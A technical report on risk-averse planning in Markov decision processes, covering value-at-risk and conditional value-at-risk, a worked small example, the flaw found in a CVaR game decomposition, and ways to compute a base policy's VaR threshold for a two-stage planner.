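# Removing risky actions with a simulated estimate of a policy's value-at-risk

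## Policies, total cost and value-at-risk

Planning under uncertainty is a part of computer science and operations research that deals with choosing a sequence of actions whose outcomes depend on chance. A planner usually looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the lowest average cost. An average can hide rare, very high-cost runs, so risk-averse planning accounts for those runs directly. One measure it uses, taken from finance, is value-at-risk, which is roughly the cost that only a small, fixed fraction of runs exceed. A planner can estimate a policy's value-at-risk by simulating the policy many times, and can then use the estimate as a limit on what later actions may risk.

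The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each action in each state, a cost and a probability for every possible next state. The relevant version, the stochastic shortest path problem, also has a start state and at least one goal state, after which there are no further costs. One of the test problems in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) is driving a car across Los Angeles. The states are points on the road network, an action takes the car along a road to another point, the cost is driving time in minutes, and the randomness comes from traffic.

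A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. An episode, or run, is one execution of the policy from the start to a goal or a time limit. The history is the sequence of states and actions in the episode so far. If only the average total cost matters, a policy can depend on the current state alone without doing worse. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this is no longer true for risk-averse aims. For example, a driver who has already lost half an hour in a jam is much closer to arriving very late than a driver at the same junction who has not, and may want to drive differently from there.

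The total cost C is the sum of the costs of all steps in an episode. It is a random quantity, and once the policy is fixed the transition probabilities determine its distribution. The measures of risk below all apply to this one distribution. (The literature calls this static risk. Dynamic risk measures penalise risk at each time step and give different answers.)

### A small example

Suppose chance moves first. With probability 0.1 the start leads to a place from which reaching the goal costs 10. With probability 0.9 it leads to a junction that offers three actions:

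- *c* costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1;
- *d* costs 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3;
- *e* costs 5 for certain.

This example is modelled on a small one in Rigter and colleagues, with costs chosen to keep the arithmetic short. It compares three policies, one for each action at the junction. Under *c* the total cost is 0 with probability 0.81, 10 with probability 0.1 and 20 with probability 0.09. Under *d* it is 0 with probability 0.63 and 10 with probability 0.37. Under *e* it is 5 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1.

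### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Fix a risk level α, the fraction of worst episodes that matter. The value-at-risk (VaR) of a policy is the smallest figure that the total cost stays at or below with probability at least 1 − α:

VaR_α(C) = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }

So at most a fraction α of episodes cost more than the VaR. For α = 0.1, the total cost must be at or below the VaR with probability at least 0.9. Under *c*, the total cost is 0 with probability 0.81 and at most 10 with probability 0.91, so the VaR is 10. It is also 10 under *d*. Under *e* it is 5, because P(C ≤ 5) is exactly 0.9.

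Notation varies a good deal between papers. Hong, Hu and Liu (2014), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Value-at-Risk and Conditional Value-at-Risk*, write α for the confidence level, so their 0.95-VaR is the VaR at α = 0.05 in this report. Hau and colleagues work with rewards rather than costs, so higher values are better and the bad tail is on the left. Replacing α with 1 − α, or flipping a sign, resolves most of these differences.

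VaR is the total cost at which the worst fraction α of episodes begins, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average total cost over those episodes. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) contrasts them as the minimum loss and the expected loss in the worst cases. Much of the finance literature calls CVaR expected shortfall, and *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) showed that the two are the same quantity.

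"The worst fraction α" needs some care when costs come in lumps. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the case of six equally likely losses with α = 5/12. The two largest losses account for 4/12 of the probability, and the missing 1/12 has to come from half of the third largest. CVaR then weights the three losses 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. The same thing happens under *c*. The worst tenth of episodes consists of the 0.09 that cost 20 plus a sliver of 0.01 from those that cost 10, so

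CVaR = (0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × 10) / 0.1 = 19.

The tempting shortcuts both miss. The average of all total costs at or above the VaR of 10 is about 14.7, and the average of those strictly above it is 20. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the general definition, lumps included, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. An equivalent form averages VaR itself over all the stricter risk levels:

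CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(C) dγ

The same two mathematicians also found a formula that gets CVaR without first locating the tail:

CVaR_α(C) = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }

One can think of t as money set aside before the episode. If the total cost exceeds t, each unit of the excess adds a penalty of 1/α, which is 10 at α = 0.1. Setting aside one more unit reduces the expected penalty by P(C > t)/α, so it is worthwhile until t reaches the VaR, where the chance of exceeding t is no longer greater than α. Under *c* the expression comes to 28 at t = 0, 19 at t = 10 and 20 at t = 20. The minimum, 19, is the CVaR, and the t that achieves it, 10, is the VaR. The formula is also popular because minimising CVaR becomes a linear programme when the loss is linear in the decision and a finite list of scenarios describes the randomness, as Sarykalin and colleagues explain.

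| Action at the junction | Expected total cost | VaR at α = 0.1 | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 2.8 | 10 | 19 |
| *d* | 3.7 | 10 | 10 |
| *e* | 5.5 | 5 (lower), 10 (upper) | 10 |

Policy *c* has the lowest average cost but by far the worst tail. The other two policies have the same CVaR, although *d*'s average cost is 1.8 lower.

### Lower and upper value-at-risk

*e* has two entries because its cumulative probability is exactly 0.9 from 5 up to 10. For any t between 5 and 10, the minimisation formula gives t + 0.1 × (10 − t)/0.1 = 10, so no single t is best. Hong and colleagues state that, in general, the minimisers fill an interval whose ends are the lower and the upper VaR.

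lower VaR = min { z : P(C ≤ z) ≥ 1 − α }

upper VaR = inf { z : P(C ≤ z) > 1 − α }

The definitions differ only in that the lower VaR requires P(C ≤ c) to be at least 1 − α, while the upper VaR requires it to be more than 1 − α. The two values are equal unless the distribution function is flat at height exactly 1 − α, meaning that a gap in cost separates the worst fraction α of episodes from the rest. *e* produces such a gap at α = 0.1, because nine episodes in ten cost 5 and one in ten costs 10. P(C ≤ 5) is exactly 0.9, so the lower VaR is 5. The probability first exceeds 0.9 at 10, so the upper VaR is 10.

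When the quantile is not unique, papers differ on which end of its range to take as the VaR. Acerbi and Tasche remark that this non-uniqueness makes it hard to say VaR has an obvious definition, and they choose the lower end in terms of cost. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) takes the lower quantile of profit, which is the upper end in terms of cost. Rigter and colleagues define VaR by the smallest-z rule, yet in their own small example they give the upper VaR, 10, although the cautious action there keeps the total cost below 10 in nine episodes out of ten. The choice matters once the VaR is used as a limit on actions, since *d* can bring the total cost to 10.

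A clean split also makes VaR jump when α changes slightly. Under *e*, both ends are 5 at α = 0.11 and 10 at α = 0.09, while CVaR moves only from about 9.5 to 10. Acerbi and Tasche proved that CVaR is continuous in the risk level for every distribution with a finite expected loss, but VaR need not be.

### Finance and the coherence debate

Trading desks developed VaR after the stock market crash of 1987, and J. P. Morgan promoted it as a general tool in the mid-1990s. In 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required public companies to disclose quantitative information about their derivative activities, and many financial institutions chose to report VaR. The Basel II accord on bank regulation then used it in capital requirements. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee conceded that VaR fails to capture tail risk. For banks that use internal models of market risk, its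 later rules base capital requirements on expected shortfall, but still use VaR to check the models against actual results.

The simplest objection to VaR is that it doesn't measure how bad the tail is. If the 20 under *c* were 2,000, the VaR would still be 10, but the CVaR would rise from 19 to 1,801. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of a trader who sells options that will almost never pay out. The trader collects a premium most of the time but has a very small chance of an enormous loss, which VaR may not reflect. In one of their case studies, the worst loss was about 20% larger for the portfolio with the best VaR than for the one with the best CVaR.

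A more formal objection to VaR is that it is not coherent. Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a sensible risk measure should satisfy four axioms. Stated for costs, they are that a position that never costs more than another should not count as riskier, adding a sure amount should raise the risk by that amount, doubling the position should double the risk, and the risk of two positions together should not exceed the sum of their separate risks. VaR violates the last axiom, called subadditivity. Suppose two independent jobs each cost 100 with probability 0.08 and otherwise nothing. At α = 0.1 each job has a VaR of 0, but the chance that neither costs anything is only about 0.85, so the VaR of the pair is 100. CVaR satisfies subadditivity here, at 80 for each job and 106.4 for the pair, and Acerbi and Tasche proved that it is coherent in general. VaR's incoherence probably matters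 more to a bank that adds up the risks of its desks than to a planner, who has one total cost per policy. Rigter and colleagues nevertheless cite it as a reason not to use VaR as a planning objective, and optimise CVaR instead.

VaR can be defended on the grounds that it ignores the extreme tail, so errors in estimating that tail don't affect it. This is useful when the tail is poorly known. Cont and colleagues took 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio, on which VaR and expected shortfall at α = 0.01 were fairly close, at 8.887 and 9.291 million dollars. They then added one more observation and varied its size. The effect on VaR stayed bounded however large the new loss was, while the effect on expected shortfall kept growing. They also proved that subadditivity and this kind of robustness conflict in general for the usual estimators.

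Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, give a second argument for VaR, based on checking forecasts. VaR is elicitable, which means that there is a scoring rule whose expected value is lowest at the true VaR, so an average score can rank competing forecasts. CVaR lacks this property. To measure the severity of tail losses, they recommend the median of the tail, which is the VaR at half the risk level. Under *c*, the median of the worst tenth of episodes is the VaR at α = 0.05, which is 20. They also observe that CVaR, too, can fail to reflect a larger catastrophic loss, since it can stay the same if the probability of the loss shrinks in proportion.

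How much of this applies to planning depends on where the distribution comes from. A bank has to infer its losses from limited data, whereas a planner with an MDP has the transition probabilities and can simulate as many episodes as time allows. Extreme costs still make a sample average noisy, but poor knowledge of the tail is a problem only to the extent that the model is wrong.

Even within finance, the robustness argument has weakened somewhat. Sarykalin and colleagues object that comparing VaR and CVaR at the same risk level is unfair, because they describe different parts of the distribution. In a credit-risk case they cite, CVaR at α = 0.05 equals VaR at α = 0.01. *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures* (Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle, 2012) argues that the classical notion of robustness does not suit risk measurement, and replaces it with an index that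 measures degrees of robustness.

For anyone who optimises, the most important reply is *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018). Earlier comparisons applied both measures to the same position, but in practice people choose positions to look good on whichever measure is in force. The paper therefore examines how an optimised position performs when the true model differs slightly from the assumed one. In the problems studied, the results were the reverse of the earlier ones, since optimising VaR generally gave fragile results and optimising expected shortfall generally gave robust ones. The small example shows the same weakness in VaR. A planner who minimises the lower VaR at α = 0.1 picks *e*, whose VaR is 5. If the chance of landing in the expensive place is really 0.101 and not 0.1, the VaR of that policy is 10, while its CVaR is 10 in either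 case.

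## The planning problem that calls for the threshold

Rigter and colleagues give their planner two aims, in order of priority. It first minimises the CVaR of the total cost. If several policies achieve the minimum, it then picks the one with the lowest expected total cost:

minimise E[C_π] over all policies π with CVaR_α(C_π) = min over π′ of CVaR_α(C_π′)

Here C_π is the total cost under policy π. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering lexicographic because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters agree.

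The second stage is needed because more than one policy can have the best CVaR, as the small example shows. A tenth of all episodes pass through the expensive place and cost 10 whatever the policy does, so at α = 0.1 no policy can have a CVaR below 10. Policies *d* and *e* both have a CVaR of 10, and *d* is better under the two-stage aim because its average cost is lower. A planner that optimises only CVaR could return either policy, and the one that Rigter and colleagues start from returns *e*.

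A planner could instead minimise a weighted sum of CVaR and expected cost, but it might then accept a worse tail in return for a better average. It could also minimise expected cost while keeping CVaR below a limit that the user sets, but the user may not know which limits are achievable. The two-stage aim needs neither a weight nor a limit, but it only helps where there are ties, and it needs exact solutions. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Rigter reports that the second stage brought no improvement for some pairs of start and goal in the Los Angeles problem. Rigter also suggests that weighted sums may be more sensible for problems too large to solve exactly.

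### CVaR as a game against an adversary

For the first stage, Rigter and colleagues use a method that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. It relies on a standard result that turns CVaR into an expected cost under altered probabilities:

CVaR_α(C) = max over ξ of E[ξC], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1

ξ assigns a multiplier to every possible episode. One can imagine an adversary who may make any episode up to 1/α times as likely, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. Under *c* at α = 0.1, the limit is 10. The adversary raises the probability of a total cost of 20 from 0.09 to 0.9, leaves the probability of a total cost of 10 at 0.1, and removes the free episodes altogether. The expected cost is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19, which is the CVaR of *c*.

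Chow and colleagues spread these multipliers over the steps of an episode. At each step the adversary multiplies the transition probabilities, and the product of the multipliers along any episode may not exceed 1/α, so the adversary can't force the worst outcome at every step. Many other robust planning methods allow this, which makes them very conservative. Chow and colleagues also saw the result as a reason to use CVaR when the model may be wrong, because a policy with a low CVaR has a low expected cost under every error in the transition probabilities within the same limit.

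The planner has to keep track of how much of the limit the adversary has used. Chow and colleagues therefore add a number y to the state, which starts at α and stays between 0 and 1. Rigter and colleagues call it the adversary's budget. The name is a little confusing, because the adversary has *more* power when y is small. Each step of the game goes as follows, with T(s, a, s′) for the true probability of moving from s to s′ under action a:

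1. In state s with budget y, the planner chooses an action a and pays its cost C(s, a).
2. The adversary chooses a multiplier ξ(s′) for each possible next state s′. Every multiplier must lie between 0 and 1/y, and the new probabilities ξ(s′)T(s, a, s′) must sum to 1.
3. Chance draws the next state from the new probabilities, and the budget becomes y · ξ(s′).

At any point, y equals α times the product of the multipliers so far. Each multiplier is at most 1/y, so y can't rise above 1 and the product can't exceed 1/α. When y = 1, no multiplier can exceed 1, and the probabilities must still sum to 1, so every multiplier must equal 1 and the adversary can't change the probabilities. When y = 0, the multipliers have no upper limit.

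The planner solves the game with a minimax Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s, y) = min over a of { C(s, a) + max over ξ of Σ ξ(s′) T(s, a, s′) V(s′, y · ξ(s′)) }

The sum runs over the next states s′. V(s, y) should be the lowest CVaR at risk level y that any policy can achieve from s, so V(start, α) should be the answer to the first stage. The planner starts with a guess for V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. Because y is continuous, the planner stores values for a limited number of budgets and interpolates between them. Chow and colleagues used 21 budgets in their experiment, and Rigter and colleagues used 30. The actions that achieve the minimum form the base policy.

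### Why the base policy is too cautious

In the small example, y is 0.1 at the start, so the adversary can use multipliers up to 10. The expensive place costs 10, while at the junction the planner can keep the cost to 5 by choosing *e*. The adversary therefore multiplies the probability of the expensive place by 10, from 0.1 to 1, and the probability of the junction by 0. The value of the game is 10, which is the correct CVaR. After the adversary's move, the budget is 1 at the expensive place and 0 at the junction.

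The adversary drops the junction because the probabilities have to sum to 1, so any probability it leaves on a low-cost episode is unavailable for a high-cost one. In general, its best choice is to multiply an episode's probability by 1/α if the episode's cost is above the VaR and by 0 if it is below. The remaining probability goes to episodes whose cost is exactly the VaR.

But real episodes still reach the junction nine times out of ten, and the base policy needs an action there. With y = 0, the Bellman equation becomes

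V(s, 0) = min over a of { C(s, a) + max over possible s′ of V(s′, 0) }

The equation no longer depends on the probabilities, except that it still excludes states with zero probability. The planner now minimises the worst-case cost-to-go, the smallest remaining cost it can guarantee under every possible outcome. The worst case is 20 for *c*, 10 for *d* and 5 for *e*, so the planner chooses *e*. Rigter and colleagues call the method CVaR-Worst-Case because of this behaviour.

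This caution doesn't lower the CVaR. When t is 10 in the formula t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α, only costs above 10 add to the expectation, and *d* never leads to one. The planner can therefore replace *e* with *d*, keep the CVaR at 10 and save 1.8 on average. It can't use *c*, which would raise the CVaR. A driver who has had light traffic for the first half of the trip may be in a similar position. The base policy could still choose the road with the shortest worst-case time, even if a road that is faster on average would be safe enough.

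Doing this in general requires that such histories always leave a safe way to continue, which Rigter and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2. If a history can occur under a CVaR-optimal policy π but has probability zero in the game, then some policy can take over from that history and guarantee a total cost no higher than the VaR of π.

The proof begins with complete episodes. Any episode that costs more than the VaR has a multiplier of 1/α, so an episode with a multiplier of zero costs at most the VaR. If an unfinished history has probability zero in the game, every way of completing it under π also has probability zero there, because multiplying zero by later multipliers still gives zero. Every completion therefore costs at most the VaR, and the planner can satisfy the proposition by continuing to follow π.

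Other policies may satisfy it too, and the second stage looks for the one with the lowest expected cost. This is why the planner needs the VaR of the base policy as a threshold. In the example, Proposition 2 is true for both the lower and the upper VaR of the base policy, but a threshold of 5 allows only *e*, while a threshold of 10 also allows *d*.

### The error in the game

In 2023, Hau and colleagues disproved Chow and colleagues' claim that the game always gives the lowest achievable CVaR and a policy that achieves it. The decomposition behind the game is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. The CVaR at one step is the adversary's worst mixture of the CVaRs at the next states, with the risk level at each state adjusted by its multiplier. Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved this earlier, and Hau and colleagues give a simpler proof. The problem arises when the planner uses the same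 decomposition to choose a policy.

Their counterexample uses rewards, so CVaR is the average over the lowest-paid fraction α of episodes. The risk level is 0.5. Chance first picks one of two states with equal probability. State 2 pays 10. In state 1 there are two actions:

- a₁ pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6;
- a₂ pays 0 for certain.

With a₂, half of the episodes return 0 and the other half return 10, so the CVaR is 0. With a₁, the worst half consists of the 0.2 of episodes that return −50 and 0.3 of the 0.5 that return 10, which gives a CVaR of (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Choosing between the actions at random doesn't help, so the best attainable CVaR is 0.

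In the game, the adversary changes the probability of state 1 from 0.5 to some number q between 0 and 1. The multiplier is q/0.5 and the budget starts at 0.5, so the budget in state 1 is q. At that risk level, a₂ has a CVaR of 0. The CVaR of a₁ is −50 if q is at most 0.4, and 100 − 60/q if q is larger, so a₁ becomes the better action once q passes 0.6. If the planner takes the better action for each q, the value of the game is

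- 10 − 10q for q up to 0.6;
- 90q − 50 for q from 0.6 upwards.

The adversary minimizes the value by setting q to 0.6, where both expressions equal 4. The method therefore returns 4, although no policy can achieve more than 0.

The reason is that the planner in the game gets to see q before it acts. Against a₂, the adversary would like to set q to 1, which would bring the value down to the true CVaR of 0. But at q = 1 the planner would switch to a₁, which pays 40 on average, so the adversary stops at 0.6. In a real episode there is no adversary and no q. Chance either leads to state 1 or doesn't, and the policy has to specify one action there in advance. In terms of costs, the Bellman equation computes the left-hand side below, while the first stage asks for the right-hand side:

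max over ξ of { min over later actions } ≤ min over policies of { max over ξ }

Chow and colleagues treated the two sides as equal when they moved the minimum over later policies outside the adversary's maximum in their proof by induction. The left-hand side can be lower, so, interpolation error aside, the method can underestimate the best achievable CVaR of a cost but can't overestimate it. Storing more budgets doesn't fix this, because the error is in the equation itself. The error also occurs with non-negative costs. If each reward is subtracted from 100 to give a cost, the method gives 96 when the best achievable CVaR is 100.

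In this example, whether the method also returns a bad policy depends on how the planner breaks a tie, because a₁ and a₂ are equally good at q = 0.6. A planner that chooses a₂ gets the best policy but the wrong value for it, while one that chooses a₁ gets a policy with a CVaR of −14. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, study a version with a third action in which the method returns a₂ at α = 0.5 even though the third action is better. The policy it returns takes a₂ in state 1 when the budget is at most 0.5, and a₁ when it is higher. The true worst case for a₂ doubles the probability of state 1, which would bring the budget there to 1. The policy takes a₁ at that budget, so the adversary in the game can never produce that worst case. Godbout and Durand prove that every gap between a policy's value in the game and its true CVaR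 comes from an inconsistency of this kind. Policies that ignore the budget have no such gap.

They also show that the method of Chow and colleagues does not provide a single solution for all risk levels, which had seemed to be one of its main attractions. In the three-action example, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach state 1 with a budget of 0.5, but each needs a different action there, so no single policy that depends only on the state and the budget can be optimal for all three.

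The error affects much other work. Hau and colleagues name several algorithms built on the same result, including an earlier one by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. The 2022 planner also uses the result to compute its base policy, and the proof of Proposition 2 relies on it by assuming that the value of the game equals the CVaR of π. If the two differ, the proof doesn't show that a history with probability zero in the game has a low total cost. The damage is limited, because a switch that keeps the total cost at or below the base policy's true VaR can't worsen that policy's CVaR, even if the policy isn't optimal.

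The method can still produce useful policies. Chow and colleagues tested it on a grid of 3,312 positions with 80 obstacles, where a vehicle had to reach a destination without colliding. They planned on an accurate map, then ran 400 trials on maps in which each obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved one cell. The policy that minimised average cost failed in more than 120 trials, while the one planned for α = 0.11 failed in 5. Its successful runs were only slightly longer, with an average cost of 18.9 compared with 18.1. This is good evidence that the method produces more cautious policies, but we can't tell from a comparison with a risk-neutral policy whether a policy with a lower CVaR was available.

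### Planners that track the cost so far

There is an older method that doesn't have this problem. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published it in 2011, and it starts from the formula that finds CVaR by minimising over t:

min over π of CVaR_α(C_π) = min over t of { t + (1/α) · min over π of E[max(C_π − t, 0)] }

This contains two minimisations and no maximum, so the minimisations can be done in either order. For a fixed t, the inner problem is an ordinary expected-cost problem in which the only penalty comes at the end, for the amount by which the total cost exceeds t. The planner needs the cost so far to calculate this penalty, so it adds that cost to the state. It then searches for the best t. Hau and colleagues state that their objection doesn't apply to methods of this kind.

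The best t is always a VaR of the policy that goes with it, so this type of planner would obtain a threshold without simulation, and the only error would come from rounding costs to a grid. It would still have to handle ties. In the small example, every t from 5 to 10 is optimal, but *d* avoids an excess at the junction only if t is 10.

Many researchers preferred the game because y lies between 0 and 1, whereas the cost so far can vary widely and may be continuous. This reason is weaker for the two-stage planner, because its second stage has to track the cost so far anyway.

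Two recent papers return to this approach. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) formulates it with costs for problems with a fixed number of steps, and includes the accumulated cost in the state at every stage. In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) address two weaknesses of the original version for problems without a time limit. It gives all its feedback at the end of an episode, and repeatedly applying its Bellman equation is guaranteed to reach the right answer only from a narrow class of starting guesses. The equation's only bounded solution is zero everywhere, which is useless.

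Their solution is to charge for the excess as it builds up. Translated into costs and without discounting, if the cost so far is x and the next step costs k, the charge for that step is

max(x + k − t, 0) − max(x − t, 0)

For any t of zero or more, these charges add up to the final excess, so the best policy is the same as before. Muni and colleagues prove that when later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the new equation has a single bounded solution, and applying the equation repeatedly converges to it. Rounding the tracked quantity down or up to a grid gives a lower and an upper bound on the best CVaR, with an error at most proportional to the grid spacing. They tested this on a small grid world in which a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. With 5,000 grid values, their policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral policy at small α and entered fewer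 craters as α fell.

The same table of values also works for every risk level, since the planner only chooses a different starting point for each α. This doesn't contradict Godbout and Durand, whose result is about policies that depend on the adversary's budget rather than the accumulated reward. Discounting is a more serious limitation for the two-stage planner. The error bound contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the stochastic shortest path problem has no discounting, so a planner for that problem would need a time limit or a different proof.

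Other recent methods learn a policy from sampled episodes, usually adjusting it using only the worst fraction α of them, which wastes most of the data. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add a term based on VaR so that the remaining episodes contribute too. This works because VaR, unlike CVaR, allows a correct step-by-step decomposition for choosing actions. Hau and colleagues proved this by writing the VaR of a reward as a maximum over ways of dividing the risk level among the next states. That maximum can be swapped with the maximum over policies. But Luo and Delage search only among policies that depend on the current state, and these may not include one with the lowest CVaR, so their method can't provide the exact optimum that the first stage requires.

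## Why the threshold is not found by listing every possible run

The planner needs the VaR of the base policy to use it as a threshold. In principle, it could list every history that can occur under the policy, sort the list from highest total cost to lowest, and add up the probabilities from the top until they reach α. The cost at that point is the upper VaR. Rigter and colleagues consider a similar exact search but decide against it because the number of histories "may be very large". Instead, they simulate the policy many times to estimate the VaR.

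Their inventory problem shows how many runs there can be. A shop decides how much stock to buy at each of 10 stages and can hold up to 20 units. A unit costs 1 to buy, brings in 3 when it sells, and costs 1 to store for each stage it stays unsold. From one stage to the next, demand changes by a whole number from −5 to 5, each equally likely. Under a fixed policy only demand is random, so 11 possible changes at each of 10 stages give 11¹⁰ = 25,937,424,601 demand sequences.

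Listing every history quickly becomes impractical as the number of stages grows. With 10 stages there are 26 billion histories, and a computer that processed a million per second would finish in about seven hours, comparable to the five and a half hours or so that Rigter and colleagues needed to compute the base policy. A million per second is optimistic, because running the base policy means working out the adversary's multipliers at every step. Even at that speed, 20 stages would take about 21 million years.

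### Which history costs exactly the value-at-risk

Rigter and colleagues describe the exact alternative as finding the "worst-possible history" in the game after the adversary has changed the probabilities. Taken literally, this description gives the wrong number in many problems. The equations in their proof show which history to look for.

The adversary drops every history that costs less than the VaR, and the histories that cost exactly the VaR share the probability left over from the more expensive ones:

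1 − P(C > VaR) / α

If this is positive, at least one history with a total cost equal to the VaR survives and none with a lower cost does, so the lowest total cost among the surviving histories is the VaR. If it is zero, the lowest is the next possible total above the lower VaR, which is the upper VaR. Either way, the lowest total cost among the surviving histories is the upper VaR. The highest is the highest total cost that can occur under the policy. The two are equal only if all the surviving histories have the same total cost, as in the small example, where it is 10.

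A small change to that example makes them differ. Suppose the expensive place costs 10 or 20 with equal probability, and the base policy still chooses *e* at the junction. The total cost is then 5 with probability 0.9, 10 with probability 0.05 and 20 with probability 0.05. At α = 0.1 the adversary drops the episodes that cost 5 and raises the other two probabilities to 0.5 each, so the CVaR is 15. The lowest cost among the remaining episodes is 10, which is the upper VaR, and the highest is 20. A planner that used 20 as its threshold would allow *c* at the junction, and the CVaR would rise from 15 to 20.

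Looking for the lowest-cost surviving run also makes the search easier. The planner can treat each combination of a state and a budget y as a node in a graph, keep only the moves to which the adversary gives a positive probability, and use a shortest-path algorithm to find the lowest-cost route from the start to a goal without listing every route. The result is fragile, because an interpolation error that leaves even a tiny probability on one lower-cost history makes that history the minimum. The planner's adversary also may not be the true worst case for the policy, because of the error that Hau and colleagues found in the game.

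### Merging histories when costs are whole numbers

A more reliable way to avoid listing every run is to merge equivalent histories. If two histories have reached the same state at the same stage with the same cost so far, and the policy will act the same way after both, then everything that can happen next is the same for both. The planner can therefore add their probabilities and discard the separate histories.

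Let p_t(s, x) be the probability of being in state s after t steps with accumulated cost x. The planner starts with probability 1 on the start state and a cost of 0, and moves the probabilities forward one step at a time:

p_{t+1}(s′, x′) = Σ p_t(s, x) · T(s, a, s′)

The sum covers every s and x for which x plus the cost of the step equals x′, and a is the action the policy takes there. After the last step, the table holds the whole distribution of total cost, and the planner can read both ends of the VaR from it. Under *d* in the original small example, the route through the expensive place has probability 0.1 and the unlucky route through the junction 0.27. Both end at the goal with a cost of 10, so their probabilities are added into one entry of 0.37.

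In the inventory problem, the state consists of the stock and the previous demand, each between 0 and 20, which makes 441 combinations. Rigter and colleagues turn profit into cost by subtracting it from 400, the highest profit possible, so the total cost is a whole number between 0 and 800. If the policy depends only on the stage, the state and perhaps the cost so far, the planner needs at most

441 × 801 × 11 × 10 ≈ 39 million

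updates. This is a loose upper limit, because many of the combinations can't occur, but it is already less than a six-hundredth of the number of histories. Doubling the number of stages raises it only to about 155 million, as there are twice as many steps and about twice as many possible totals.

The table also works when the number of histories is infinite. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (Haase, Kiefer and Lohrey, 2016) gives the example of an airport where some passengers have to repeat a five-minute security screening, possibly any number of times. An operator who wants to know how many passengers get through within 30 minutes only needs a table that goes up to 30 minutes. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) makes the general point that there is no need to track costs above the limit.

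Costs that aren't whole numbers have to be rounded to a grid. Rounding the cost of each step up to the next grid point gives a VaR at least as high as the true one, and rounding down gives a VaR at most as high. With T steps and a grid spacing of h, the two estimates differ by at most T × h, so neither is off by more than that.

### Policies that depend on the adversary's budget

The base policy doesn't quite fit this scheme, because its actions depend on y as well as on the state. Two histories that reach the same state at the same cost may leave the adversary with different budgets. The policy may then act differently after each, so the planner can merge them only if their budgets also match.

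Rigter and colleagues call the state space continuous because y is continuous, although the MDP itself has finitely many states. A fixed policy can produce only finitely many values of y in 10 stages, but in the worst case every history has its own value, and the planner again needs 26 billion entries.

Some histories still merge exactly, because once y reaches 0 or 1, as it does after the first move in the small example, it stays there. For budgets in between, the planner could round y to a grid. With the 30 values that Rigter and colleagues use for the game, the limit for the inventory problem rises to about 1.2 billion updates. A computer can manage that, but rounding y may change the action the policy takes, so the result is the exact VaR of a slightly different policy. The planner could avoid this mismatch by also rounding y when it executes the policy, though the rounded policy might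 have a slightly worse CVaR.

A simulation avoids all of this because each run has one state, one cost so far and one value of y, so the program never has to merge anything. This is probably a better reason to simulate than the number of histories.

### Continuous states

When states are continuous, such as the exact position of a robot, the possible histories are uncountable, so even an infinite list could not include them all. Each history also typically has probability zero. The planner has to divide the states into cells or sample. In *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion*, Xia and Pan (2025) divide the states in a model of a local electricity network. They allow stored energy to change only in steps of 0.1, which gives 31 storage levels, and the full model has 1,116 states.

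Sampling can estimate the VaR of a continuous problem, because a fixed fraction of episodes lies above it and a large sample will contain some of them. Sampling can't reliably find the worst case, because the highest cost in a sample may be far below the highest possible cost. For example, an outcome with a probability of one in a million has a 98% chance of not appearing in 20,000 runs. This is also true in finite problems, but there the planner can get the worst case from the model by checking which transitions have a positive probability.

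### Dynamic programming for value-at-risk

Xia and Pan calculate the distribution from the other end. They work with rewards, but the same recursion applies to costs. Let F_t(s, b) be the probability that the policy reaches the end from state s at stage t without spending more than b. After the last step, F is 1 if b is at least 0, and otherwise 0. For earlier steps,

F_t(s, b) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · F_{t+1}(s′, b − C(s, a))

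where the sum runs over the next states. The lower VaR is the smallest b for which F_0(start, b) is at least 1 − α. The policy may depend on b, the amount still left to spend, which carries the same information as the cost so far.

They also use the recursion to find the policy with the best VaR. For costs, the procedure goes like this:

1. Calculate the VaR of the current policy.
2. Take the next lower total cost that is possible in the problem.
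3. Find the policy with the highest probability of staying at or below that cost.
4. If the probability is at least 1 − α, switch to the new policy and repeat. If not, the current policy is optimal.

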